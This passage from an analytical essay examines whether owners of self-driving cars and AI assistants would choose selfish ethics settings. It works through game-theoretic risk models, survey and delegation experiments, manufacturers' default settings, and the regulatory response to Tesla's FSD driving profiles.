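The same reasoning applies to a whole population. In this model, which is not Gogoll and Müller's and uses invented numbers, everyone owns a self-driving car. Each year, each person has a 1 in a million chance of being the only passenger in a car that must kill either its passenger or k = 3 other people. Each such crash involves three others for every passenger, so a person's yearly chance of being one of the others is 3 in a million.

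If every car minimises harm, people die only when they are the passenger, and each person's yearly risk is 1 in a million. If every car is selfish, people die only when they are among the others, and the risk is 3 in a million. A single selfish owner in a population of harm-minimisers faces no risk from these crashes, because both her own car and everyone else's protect her. A single harm-minimiser among selfish owners can die in either role, so her risk is 4 in a million.

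| Yearly risk of death, per million | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Own car minimises harm** | 1 | 4 |
| **Own car is selfish** | 0 | 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, a selfish setting lowers the owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million. It raises everyone else's combined risk by 3 in a million, but spread across a country of 60 million, each person's share is too small to notice. If all 60 million choose selfish settings, these crashes kill 180 people a year instead of 60.

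Cars don't have to be impartial to avoid this. With one life against three, a car with the ethical knob sacrifices its passenger whenever x is below 0.75, so an owner could value her own life at twice a stranger's (x = 0.67) without adding any deaths in the model. Settings above 0.75 cause the extra deaths. In crashes where the numbers of lives at stake are closer, the limit would be lower.

A harm-minimising rule would also save four people in a car over three pedestrians, but sacrifice someone travelling alone to save the same three. Gogoll and Müller consider whether a mandatory setting would therefore encourage people to share cars. They think this depends on things like how much people value time alone, and they point out that less traffic might also mean fewer accidents. People could also pay others to ride with them for protection, though Gogoll and Müller think this is highly unlikely.

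### When restraint doesn't pay

The dilemma disappears if only one other person is at risk (k = 1). Each person then faces a risk of 1 in a million whether cars always sacrifice the passenger or always protect the passenger. The choice of rule changes who dies but not how many, so owners gain nothing by agreeing to sacrifice passengers. The tunnel case, with one passenger and one child, is a crash of this type, so Gogoll and Müller's argument doesn't explain what might be wrong with driving on.

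But the argument applies to a single pedestrian if the risks are unequal. Suppose swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight would certainly kill the pedestrian. If people are equally likely to be in either position, having everyone's car swerve cuts each person's risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. So k is the ratio of expected deaths from going straight to expected deaths from swerving, which here is 10. Such cases are probably more common than crashes where somebody is certain to die whatever the car does, so the argument may be more relevant to ordinary driving than to trolley problems.

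The more serious limit is the assumption that owners are as likely as anyone else to be in the car's path. Suppose only 10 million of a country's 50 million people own self-driving cars, and owners make up a fraction f = 0.2 of the people in the cars' path, while the rest are people who walk, cycle or take the bus. An owner still has a 1 in a million chance of being the passenger, but now only a 0.6 in a million chance of being among the three others.

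| Deaths per year | Owners | Non-owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cars minimise harm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All cars are selfish | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Owners as a group are now safer if every car is selfish, so they have no dilemma among themselves. If they voted for their own safety, they would reject a harm-minimising rule. In general, owners gain from joint restraint only when f × k is greater than 1, which requires k to be above 5 when f = 0.2. Their own interest would still justify sparing a pedestrian at a 10 per cent risk to the passenger (k = 10), but not sacrificing a passenger to save three pedestrians (k = 3).

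The value of f depends on how many people own these cars and on how much those owners walk and cycle. It would be lowest in the early years, when few people could afford one. If almost everybody eventually travelled in self-driving cars, f would be close to 1 and the original argument would hold.

Until then, a mandate needs an argument from fairness. In the example, selfish settings save four owners a year and kill 24 people who get little or nothing from the cars. The pedestrians are like people downstream from a factory, who suffer its pollution without being in a prisoner's dilemma with its managers. Someone who didn't know whether she would be an owner would still choose the harm-minimising rule, since her average risk would be 0.2 in a million instead of 0.6. Gogoll and Müller describe their approach as contractarian, deriving rules from what people would agree to, and the equal chances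 in their three-person example have the same effect as not knowing. The argument from not knowing is a good one, but it appeals to impartiality, so it can't persuade an actual owner that the rule is in her interest, which is what Gogoll and Müller set out to show.

They also leave open whom their mandatory setting would protect. It would follow one maxim, "Minimize the harm for all people affected!", and they ask in a note whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians or only people in vehicles. If it covers only people in vehicles, the argument from mutual advantage works well, since riders will often be in the path of each other's cars. But the rule would then not protect pedestrians, who are least able to protect themselves.

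*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes crash choices as social dilemmas and explains them with the two-person prisoner's dilemma. This fits two owners who might each be the passenger or the pedestrian, but a pedestrian who never rides in a self-driving car has no setting to choose. That difference affects how researchers set up experiments.

### Does a lower risk for everyone settle it?

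Even with f = 1, the argument may also justify policies that seem unacceptable. Bracanović discusses the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which everyone receives a number and doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. The lottery would lower everybody's risk of dying, for the same reason that harm-minimising cars do, but hardly anyone would want to live under it. One possible reason, which Bracanović takes from Harris, is the terror and distress it would cause. Bracanović suspects that mandatory settings would have similar side effects.

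I expect the fear to be much weaker for cars, since the risk is 1 in a million a year, and pedestrians would also have reason to fear a road full of selfish cars. A better reply is that the healthy person in the lottery threatens nobody, while the passenger's car is about to kill three people.

The model also leaves out the people who, as Contissa and colleagues feared, would reject a mandatory setting and keep driving themselves. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found that respondents in Britain and Japan were less willing to buy a self-driving car with a mandatory setting than one with a choice. If enough people keep driving themselves, the extra crashes could kill as many people as the setting saves.

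### Conscience, social pressure and industry standards

The step from a few selfish owners to a wholly selfish population is less certain than the rest of the argument. In the model with k = 3 and f = 1, if a tenth of owners are selfish, their risk is 0.3 in a million and everyone else's is 1.3. If half are selfish, the figures are 1.5 and 2.5. Switching to the selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 1 in a million, however many others have switched. But the harm-minimisers' risk grows as others switch, and perhaps so does their sense that others are exploiting them.

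An owner who chose the setting because she wanted fewer people to die has no reason to change it. Her car still saves three people by sacrificing one, whether or not other cars would do the same for her. Gogoll and Müller's prediction holds for people who follow their own interest and for conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if they expect others to. Many owners may be like that. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when people choose among risks instead of certain deaths, because their German participants accepted some risk for the sake of other road users. This wouldn't change the numbers in the table, but fewer owners might act on them.

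The temptation to choose a selfish setting is also small. If an owner would pay £2 to remove a 1 in a million risk of death, a selfish setting is worth £2 a year to her, and slight guilt could outweigh that. But people choosing on a screen whether the car should save them or strangers will probably imagine the crash without considering how unlikely it is.

Gogoll and Müller don't think informal sanctions can keep owners to the moral setting, and they are probably right about this. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, note that informal sanctions have played a key role throughout history in enforcing norms and providing public goods, but also that punishment by peers often causes large efficiency losses. Punishing takes effort, and the target loses something too. Everybody benefits from a norm whoever enforces it, so people are tempted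 to leave the enforcement to others, which creates a second social dilemma.

Social pressure is particularly unsuited to enforcing norms about crash settings. Neighbours can see a person dropping litter, but they can't see that his car has a selfish setting. The setting may never have any effect, and if it does, the people with the strongest reason to complain will be dead. Social pressure could work only if owners told others their settings or others could read them.

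Makers could agree among themselves on a harm-minimising standard. Gogoll and Müller object that such agreements are hard to reach when important carmakers are spread around the world, and especially hard when customers don't want the standard. A maker that broke the agreement could sell protection to customers who would pay for it, so the makers would face a dilemma much like their customers'. Gogoll and Müller therefore propose an industry standard that the government prescribes and that binds manufacturers directly.

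### Assistants and shared resources

AI assistants create the same problem on a smaller scale and far more often. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot. The pot grows, and all players share it equally, including those who put nothing in.

Suppose four households share an electric car charger, and once a week each household's assistant decides whether to spend £1 on its upkeep. Each £1 prevents £1.60 of costs from breakdowns, which is 40p for each household. The households start with £1 each, and they end the week with these amounts:

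- If all four pay, each has £1.60.
- If nobody pays, each has £1.
- If one household doesn't pay and the others do, it has £2.20 and they have £1.20 each.
- If only one household pays, it has 40p and the others have £1.40 each.

A payment costs the household £1 and brings it 40p, a net loss of 60p. It brings the other three £1.20 altogether. An assistant that gives other people's gains a weight of α therefore pays when α × 1.20 is at least 0.60, that is, when α is at least 0.5. With n households and a return of r for every £1, the threshold is

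α ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

If the other households have α at 0.5 or higher, an owner who sets hers to 0.49 gains 60p a week. Her assistant still counts a neighbour's pound as worth nearly half of hers, and it may behave considerately in every other way. But if all four owners do the same, they each get £1 instead of £1.60, which is no more than they would get if they had all set α to zero.

An owner who cares about her neighbours half as much as herself gains nothing, by her own standards, from lowering her assistant's setting from 0.5 to 0.49. The trouble comes from owners who care less than that, or who set the assistant to be a little tougher than they are.

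The necessary weight also depends on how much good a payment does:

| Return on each £1 (r) | Lowest α at which one of four assistants pays |
|---|---|
| £1.10 | 0.88 |
| £1.60 | 0.50 |
| £3 | 0.11 |
| £4 or more | 0 |

When r is 4 or more, each household gets back at least the £1 it spends, so even a fully selfish assistant pays. When r is below 1, the payment is a waste, and an impartial assistant doesn't make it. The dilemma arises only when r is between 1 and 4, and only α = 1 guarantees cooperation across that range. An assistant with α = 0.3 would help to pay for a very useful repair but refuse a moderately useful one. Group size matters less. With r = 1.6, the α needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 for four households to 0.58 for ten, and stays below 0.625 however many join.

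### What repetition changes

The four households will share the charger for years, which gives even a selfish assistant a reason to pay. Suppose each assistant pays as long as everybody paid the week before, and otherwise stops for good. A household that skips a payment gains 60p that week but loses 60p in every later week, because it gets £1 instead of £1.60. A household therefore does at least as well by paying if, each week, the arrangement has at least an even chance of continuing into the next. In that case, an assistant with α = 0 that plans ahead would keep paying, so selfish settings need not cause harm here.

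This works only if the assistants can tell who paid, and it works much better in small groups. Stopping payment punishes the neighbours who paid as well as the one who didn't, and is a harsh response to a mistake. If each assistant accidentally misses 1 per cent of its payments, four of them will cooperate for about 25 weeks on average before one misses a payment. With fifty assistants, the average is under three weeks. More forgiving strategies, such as resuming payment after a week, last longer but reduce the penalty for occasional cheating.

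Reputation can have some of the same effect among strangers. A restaurant that remembers who cancelled late can refuse the next booking, so an owner who expects to book there again has a reason not to let their assistant cancel late. The seller of the car with the worn gearbox never hears from the buyer again, so only a public review could penalize him for his assistant's silence. Owners could also escape the effects of a bad record by having their assistant book under another name.

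Repeated encounters do almost nothing to discourage selfish settings in fatal crashes, because two people who meet in one are very unlikely to meet in another, and the victim can't retaliate. If an owner switches to a selfish setting because she has read about other selfish owners, she endangers whoever happens to be in front of her car, and that person may well have chosen to minimise harm.

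## What people say they would choose and buy

Gogoll and Müller predicted that owners who could choose their car's ethics settings would drift towards selfish ones. Nobody sells a car with adjustable ethics settings, so there are no sales figures to test this. The evidence comes from surveys and from small experiments in which people set up an agent to act for them.

### The American surveys of 2015

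Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each to judge scenarios in which a self-driving car could save either its passengers or pedestrians.

Most respondents thought that a self-driving car should minimise deaths. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 people said it was more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), their median rating was 85 for the most moral programme, but 70 for the one they expected cars to have.

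In a survey of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, so few would ask the passenger to die in the tunnel case. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. It was lower when people imagined a relative in the car with them, but it stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

Respondents' answers changed when Bonnefon and colleagues asked what they would buy. On a scale up to 100, respondents gave a median likelihood of 50 for buying a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to minimise deaths.

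In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several programs for self-driving cars. A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves. The gap here is smaller, and 33 points is not a clear rejection.

Bonnefon and colleagues interpret this pattern as a social dilemma. People want other cars to minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers, so each is tempted to free-ride on everyone else's restraint. The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, and people who saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome one.

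In a survey of 376 people, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. Support was higher for cars than for human drivers, but it was only about 40 out of 100 even for a car that could save ten people. In the last survey, of 393 people, support was about the same when respondents imagined riding alone.

The survey results make the social dilemma less certain than the article's title suggests. A prisoner's dilemma requires that people prefer a world where everyone is restrained to one where everyone is selfish (R > P). The surveys show that people want others to be restrained and themselves to be protected, which doesn't establish that preference. The questions about a law come closest to testing it, but people may have disliked being compelled rather than the outcome.

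Survey respondents may also have forgotten that they are sometimes pedestrians. With ten lives at stake against one, k = 10 in the previous section's model, so owners gain from joint restraint if they make up more than a tenth of the people in the cars' path. But the surveys mostly cast respondents as passengers. Takaguchi and colleagues cite two German studies in which people who took a pedestrian's perspective were more willing to endanger the car's occupants.

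### A choice of programmes in Britain and Japan

In 2021 and early 2022, Takaguchi and colleagues asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan to imagine buying a self-driving car in ten years' time, at the same price as an ordinary one, and to pick a programme for it. The car could always save pedestrians, always save its occupants, save the greater number, or choose at random. The first three options correspond to the altruistic, egoistic and impartial positions of the ethical knob. None of the American surveys let people choose from a full range of settings for a car they would own.

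The researchers then asked people to choose again while imagining a young relative who would often ride in the car, and once more while imagining one who would often be a pedestrian.

| Programme people would buy | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 46% | 25% |
| Save pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
| Save occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Save occupants, with a young relative often in the car | 57% | 40% |
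| Save pedestrians, with a young relative often on foot | 50% | 74% |

Fewer than a quarter of people in either country picked the selfish programme when their family wasn't mentioned. This is the best evidence against the assumption that people will choose selfishly if they are free to choose. The Japanese answers also fit the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected about 40 million judgements on such crashes. In that survey, respondents from Japan and other countries in an "Eastern" cluster had a stronger preference for saving pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including a strong sense of social responsibility, lower car ownership, and news coverage of elderly drivers hitting pedestrians.

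However, always saving pedestrians doesn't minimise deaths when the car carries more people than are in its path. If Japanese owners chose as they said they would, many of their cars would protect pedestrians even when that meant more deaths, rather than favour passengers as Gogoll and Müller feared.

Contissa and colleagues wanted a control inside the car partly so that owners could change the setting when a child was on board. The British figures on relatives suggest that many owners would then choose the selfish setting. A survey that asks for one setting per car may therefore understate how often cars would be set to selfish.

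### The utility paradox

A mandatory setting could cause more deaths than it prevents if it led enough people to keep driving themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the utility paradox. Whether it would happen depends on how many buyers the rule deters and how often crashes occur in which the setting matters.

Bonnefon and colleagues had already warned of this because of their last survey, in which the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government didn't regulate its crash programme and 21 if it required the programme to minimise deaths. They also cautioned that these answers reflected public feeling "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not last.

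Takaguchi and colleagues told participants in Britain and Japan that self-driving cars would cut accidents by 90 to 94 per cent. Before any mention of crash programmes, 74 per cent of the British and 82 per cent of the Japanese said they would probably buy one. When asked about cars that all had to follow the same programme, only 47 per cent of the British said they probably would if all cars saved their occupants, and 60 per cent of the Japanese said so if all cars saved pedestrians.

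The paper concludes from this that offering a choice would produce the highest sales. But nobody was asked how likely they were to buy a car that let them choose. The higher figures come from a question that didn't mention crashes, so part of the drop may come from reminding people that these cars sometimes kill.

A better comparison from the same data is the share of people who would buy under at least one of the three mandated programmes. Among the British this was 77 per cent, since 23 per cent were unlikely or undecided buyers under all three, and among the Japanese it was 79 per cent. These people would presumably also buy if they could choose that programme themselves. Both figures are close to the original answers and well above the 47 and 60 per cent, so the conclusion still seems to hold. Only 12 per cent of the British and 14 per cent of the Japanese would buy whatever the programme.

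But the reason for the drop is unclear. If buyers mainly feared that their own car would sacrifice them, a rule requiring cars to protect their occupants should have put off fewer people than one requiring them to save the greater number. In Britain, the average likelihood of buying fell from 5.1 at the start to 4.1 on a seven-point scale under either rule. Some people evidently objected to the selfish rule on moral grounds, and others may have wanted to choose for themselves.

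Takaguchi and colleagues also estimated how much money the programmes are worth to people. Participants chose between pairs of cars with different programmes, priced at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000, or the equivalent in yen. The table shows how the average participant valued a switch away from a car that saves the greater number.

| Switch to a car that saves | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Its occupants | Like paying £3,170 more | Like paying £6,470 more |
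| Pedestrians | Like paying £10,700 more | Like paying £4,180 less |

The £10,700 is a projection by the statistical model, because the prices in the survey never differed by more than £8,000. Participants also disagreed with one another, which the averages don't show. In these choices, about a third of participants in each country (65 of 186 British and 105 of 346 Japanese) preferred a car that saves its occupants to one that saves the greater number. So a maker could find many customers for a selfish setting, even though the average customer would want a discount to accept it.

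### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys bought a car, and their answers could be biased in either direction. People like to seem decent, so real buyers may be more selfish than respondents said they would be. But respondents also had to imagine a crash that would definitely kill someone, so they may have overstated how much they would care about protection when buying a car.

People's preferences change when death is no longer certain. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a 2023 critique of these surveys, describes a study in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this led to the best result. More drivers wanted the car to swerve when the probabilities were unknown than when they were known.

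In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) moved furthest from the trolley problem by asking a representative sample of Germans to position a car between two other vehicles. Horasis explains that participants were told the risk of an accident was low but never zero, and that it depended only on distance. Staying in the middle therefore gave the fewest accidents, but people's choices differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions. They cared about who bore the risk as well as how much there was, which the other surveys can't show because they used all-or-nothing programmes.

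People also contradict themselves within one questionnaire. Of the 186 British participants, more than 40 said they would buy a car that saves pedestrians, but only 25 preferred that car to one that saves the greater number when the choices involved prices. Some may not have thought hard about it, or seeing prices may have changed their minds.

For these reasons, the comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages. When the same people call a car moral but say they wouldn't buy it, or change their choice once they imagine a child on board, the difference is probably real. A figure such as 23 per cent for the selfish programme is much weaker evidence of what the market would look like. The contrast between Britain and Japan falls between the two in reliability, because it is large and agrees with earlier research, but the participants were volunteers from two different online job sites.

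Surveys about who should control the setting have similar problems. The Conversation reported the 2014 poll of Robohub readers under the heading "People want choice", but slightly more respondents wanted lawmakers or manufacturers to decide than wanted the user to decide.

### Setting an agent when money is at stake

Experiments that pay real money avoid some of these problems, and several involve agents rather than cars. The experiment closest to a selfish setting is in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). This study is also the source of the earlier point that people request more dishonesty when they can set a goal. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. An honest report would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes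 would earn 60.

Some participants reported their die rolls themselves, and 95 per cent of them were honest. Others let a machine report for them and set it with a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five notches in between. Only about 15 per cent of them chose full accuracy. This comparison counts everyone else as at least partly dishonest, even those who moved the dial a single notch, but the gap between 95 and 15 per cent is too large for that to explain.

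Using a dial affected people's dishonesty more than delegating to a machine did. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in their own words, about a quarter said they had asked for some dishonesty, and people asked for no more dishonesty from a machine than from a human agent. People might therefore give more selfish instructions to an assistant with a slider from "considerate" to "get me the most" than to one they instruct in plain language. However, dishonesty in the dice task cost the researchers money, and people might be more careful about deceiving a buyer who needs a working gearbox.

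People can also set an agent by answering a questionnaire. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), participants answered seven either/or questions to personalise how a language model would decide for them in economic games. The published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), reports that people handed over about 41 per cent of their decisions when the other side couldn't tell who had decided. So many people will let an assistant deal with others for them after a very short set-up.

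People seem to want somewhat different things from an assistant when nobody mentions a conflict of interests. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49 per cent of respondents asked for truthfulness, 12 per cent mentioned equality or social justice, and no one asked for wealth. But some may only want an assistant that is truthful to its owner, so these answers are weak evidence of how people think it should treat someone buying from that owner.

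### Agents that share a risk

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested agents in a game that resembles the shared charger. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, they keep what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose everything. Players who each pay an equal share of 2 units a round reach the target and keep 20 each.

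In one version, 48 people configured an agent to play for them. Each set the agent's first payment, a threshold for what the other five had paid in the previous round, and what the agent would pay when the others were above, at or below it. They couldn't change the agent after the game began. Seven of the eight groups reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups whose members picked one of five ready-made agents and 8 of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves.

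Only four of the 48 people configured an agent that never paid. About 31 per cent had theirs pay 2 units every round, and 41 per cent chose an agent that paid when the others were paying too little. 10 per cent chose one that paid more when the others paid more, as a conditional cooperator would. If most owners chose as these people did, a few selfish neighbours wouldn't cause the general switch to selfishness that Gogoll and Müller expected.

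However, cooperation is easier in this game than in a crash. If the others each contribute their equal share, a player who does the same keeps 20 units for certain. A player who contributes nothing makes the group miss its target and has a one in ten chance of keeping 40 units, which is worth 4 on average. Even a fully selfish owner would therefore want the agent to contribute. Choosing a selfish crash setting has no such penalty.

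The sample was also small, and one more failure among the eight groups would have cut their success rate from 88 to 75 per cent. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the participants were mainly university students and that Covid-19 prevented further sessions.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had configured an agent were more willing to use one again than those who had picked a ready-made one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues attributed this to a wish to keep control. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests another explanation, that players using agents ended up with quite unequal amounts.

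A larger experiment did not repeat the success. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people in groups of four and cut the chance of losing everything to 50 per cent. At that risk, paying nothing leaves a player with as much on average as paying an equal share, if nobody else makes up the shortfall. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents reached the target (59 per cent), compared with 37 of the 44 groups without them (84 per cent).

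The difference came from imprecise payments rather than selfishness. People with agents paid into the account more often than people without, but the agents followed fixed instructions, so their groups tended to pay too much or too little. Players without agents saw the total each round and could adjust their payments as the target came closer.

Terrucha and colleagues then ran an unannounced second game, in which people could reprogram their agents. Those whose group had failed in the first game raised their payments considerably. Failed groups without agents tended to fall even further short of the target.

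People might not be as generous when setting an agent to bargain. Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people who designed agents to negotiate or trade made them more selfish than people usually are when they deal with each other directly. In the shared account a player gains when the group succeeds, but in a price negotiation one side's gain is the other's loss. An owner might therefore set the same assistant to pay its share of the charger and to bargain hard with the buyer of a used car.

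## How competition between makers shapes the default

The people in those experiments set up their own agents, but most owners of a car or an AI assistant can skip that step and use the maker's default. Selfish settings could therefore become normal in two ways. Owners could change their own settings to favour themselves, one after another, as Gogoll and Müller described. Or a maker could ship a selfish default because it expects to sell more, and owners who never change the settings would get a selfish car without having chosen one.

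The second process requires four steps. Buyers must favour products that put them first, a maker must change its default in response, most owners must keep that default, and rivals must follow to avoid losing sales. The surveys give some support to the first step, especially when people imagine a child in the car. The evidence that owners keep defaults is strong, but it comes from a different field.

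### Whether owners keep the default

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that stopped requiring new employees to sign up for its retirement savings plan and instead enrolled them unless they opted out. The plan's financial terms stayed the same. Among the new employees, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of earlier recruits with a similar length of service.

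Published studies probably overstate the effect of such "nudges", because journals prefer striking results. A large review in 2022 put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they found the corrected evidence inconclusive. The correction has little bearing on the savings result, which comes from one company's records of what its employees did, but it gives reason not to expect every default to work as well.

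If a default influenced crash settings as much as it influenced savings plans, 37 out of 100 owners would have a selfish setting only because the maker had picked it. In the earlier model with three lives against one and 60 million owners, that would mean about 44 extra deaths a year. Owners might be even less likely to change a crash setting than a savings plan, since they could keep a car for ten years without the setting ever taking effect. They should be more likely to change the driving style, because they feel it on every trip.

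### When a selfish default would pay

Inattention also weakens the maker's incentive to set a selfish default. Someone who never opens the settings menu probably didn't compare menus before buying, so a selfish default attracts them only if they hear about it from an advert, a review or a salesperson.

Suppose two makers have 50 buyers each, and if only one ships a selfish default, it takes 10 buyers from the other. Lawsuits, fines and bad press cost any maker with a selfish default as much as losing c buyers. Switching to a selfish default then gains a maker the equivalent of 10 − c buyers, whether or not its rival has switched. If c is 4, both switch and each ends up with the equivalent of 46 buyers instead of 50, so the makers are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. If c is 12, neither switches. If buyers barely notice defaults and a selfish one attracts only 2 buyers instead of 10,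 a penalty worth more than 2 buyers is enough to keep both makers from switching.

Mercedes-Benz faced that penalty early. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, one of its safety managers, told the magazine Car and Driver that if you know you can save one person, you should save that one, meaning the person in the car. He reasoned that nobody can tell what will happen to the people outside after the car has sacrificed its occupants for them. News reports took this to mean that Mercedes would put its customers ahead of pedestrians. Daimler, the parent company, soon answered that the magazine had misquoted him, and that neither programmers nor automated systems are allowed to weigh one human life against another.

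Von Hugo's reasoning isn't necessarily selfish. An impartial car would also protect its passenger if swerving would certainly kill him and going straight had only a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. But applying "save the one in the car" to every crash is the same as setting the knob to x = 1. Daimler could have advertised that rule to buyers but disowned it, which suggests it expected c to exceed the gain. We can't tell from the retraction how its cars would behave.

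### Tesla's driving profiles

The closest thing to a selfish setting on sale is the choice of driving styles in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches and stays ready to take over.

Tesla first tested a style called "Mad Max" in 2018, for Autopilot, FSD's predecessor. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, the company removed it after a public outcry. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, still defended the idea in 2019. He said that accepting "a nonzero chance of a fender bender" was the only way to get through Los Angeles traffic, and that drivers would have a choice about it. That choice would not extend to the driver of the other car.

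In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made Tesla recall the test version of Full Self-Driving because it rolled through stop signs, according to Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*. Tesla had deliberately included this behavior in its more assertive driving profiles, so the recall in effect set a minimum safety standard for them.

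Tesla brought back its Mad Max profile in October 2025, about a week after adding a slow profile called Sloth. Tesla told owners in the release notes, reprinted in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025), that a more assertive profile now meant a higher maximum speed. The table compares the descriptions in the owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* with what the columnist Larry Magid saw when he tried the profiles on his own car, as described in his *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*.

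| Profile | Tesla's description | Magid's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | The only one to stay within the limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes, few lane changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Normal speed, matching traffic | 5 to 10 mph over, including 30 mph in a 20 mph school zone |
| Hurry | Faster, more lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 mph zone |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes | Didn't dare try it |

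No children were around when Magid passed the school. He was one driver testing one software version, but Electrek reported that within a day of the release, people had seen cars in Mad Max mode going more than 15 mph over the limit and rolling through stop signs again.

On 24 October 2025 NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information about Mad Max mode. It added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws. Reuters also reported that the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD earlier that month, citing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports came before Mad Max returned, so they are evidence about FSD in general. Tesla didn't answer Reuters' questions, but it had reposted a social media message recommending the mode to anyone "running late".

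Tesla's manual, however, gives Sloth, its most cautious profile, as the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) guesses that the company wants nervous beginners to build up trust, and that a cautious default helps with regulators. So the maker that comes closest to selling selfishness promotes its most aggressive profile without making it the default. This fits the idea that buyers notice what a car can do more than its default settings. But the cautious default offers little protection, because the car remembers the last profile the driver selected. A driver who is running late can switch profiles with one roll of the scroll wheel, and the new profile then applies to every later trip until the driver changes it back.

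Tesla has also narrowed the choice. Drivers used to be able to set their own maximum speed, but now they can only pick a profile, which combines speed with lane-change behavior. Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Confirms It Won't Restore FSD's Custom Max Speed Feature* (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI ruled out bringing the old control back. An owner who wants to keep to the speed limit without using the Sloth profile has to drive manually.

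### Two directions in late 2026

Tesla has continued to loosen FSD's limits in the United States. In November 2026 it began releasing version 15 to a first group of owners. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the software checks drivers' attention less strictly in the faster profiles, even though NHTSA holds the driver fully responsible. The new version can also slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can cancel the slowdown by choosing a faster profile. Slowing for cameras mostly protects the owner from a fine, though Tesla also lists better speed handling in school zones.

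European regulators have resisted these settings. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave FSD a provisional approval in April 2026, and the European version let drivers set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the speed limit. In September the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, criticised this in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* quotes the UN rule that the council relied on, which bars a system from letting the driver set a default margin above the limit. The council also objected to a function that can base its maximum speed partly on surrounding traffic, because those cars may be speeding. Under that function, other people's selfish driving would raise the speed of an owner who had never asked for it.

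Germany's transport ministry then agreed in October to support approval across the EU if speeds were capped at 10 per cent above the limit, conceding that slight speeding can smooth traffic, Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. RDW approved the change on 3 November. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the highest speed a driver can select falls from 75 to 55. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts, as Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) explains, so an owner who wants to speed has to raise it again on every trip. That is a much firmer default than Sloth. Ten European countries allow the system, and according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December.

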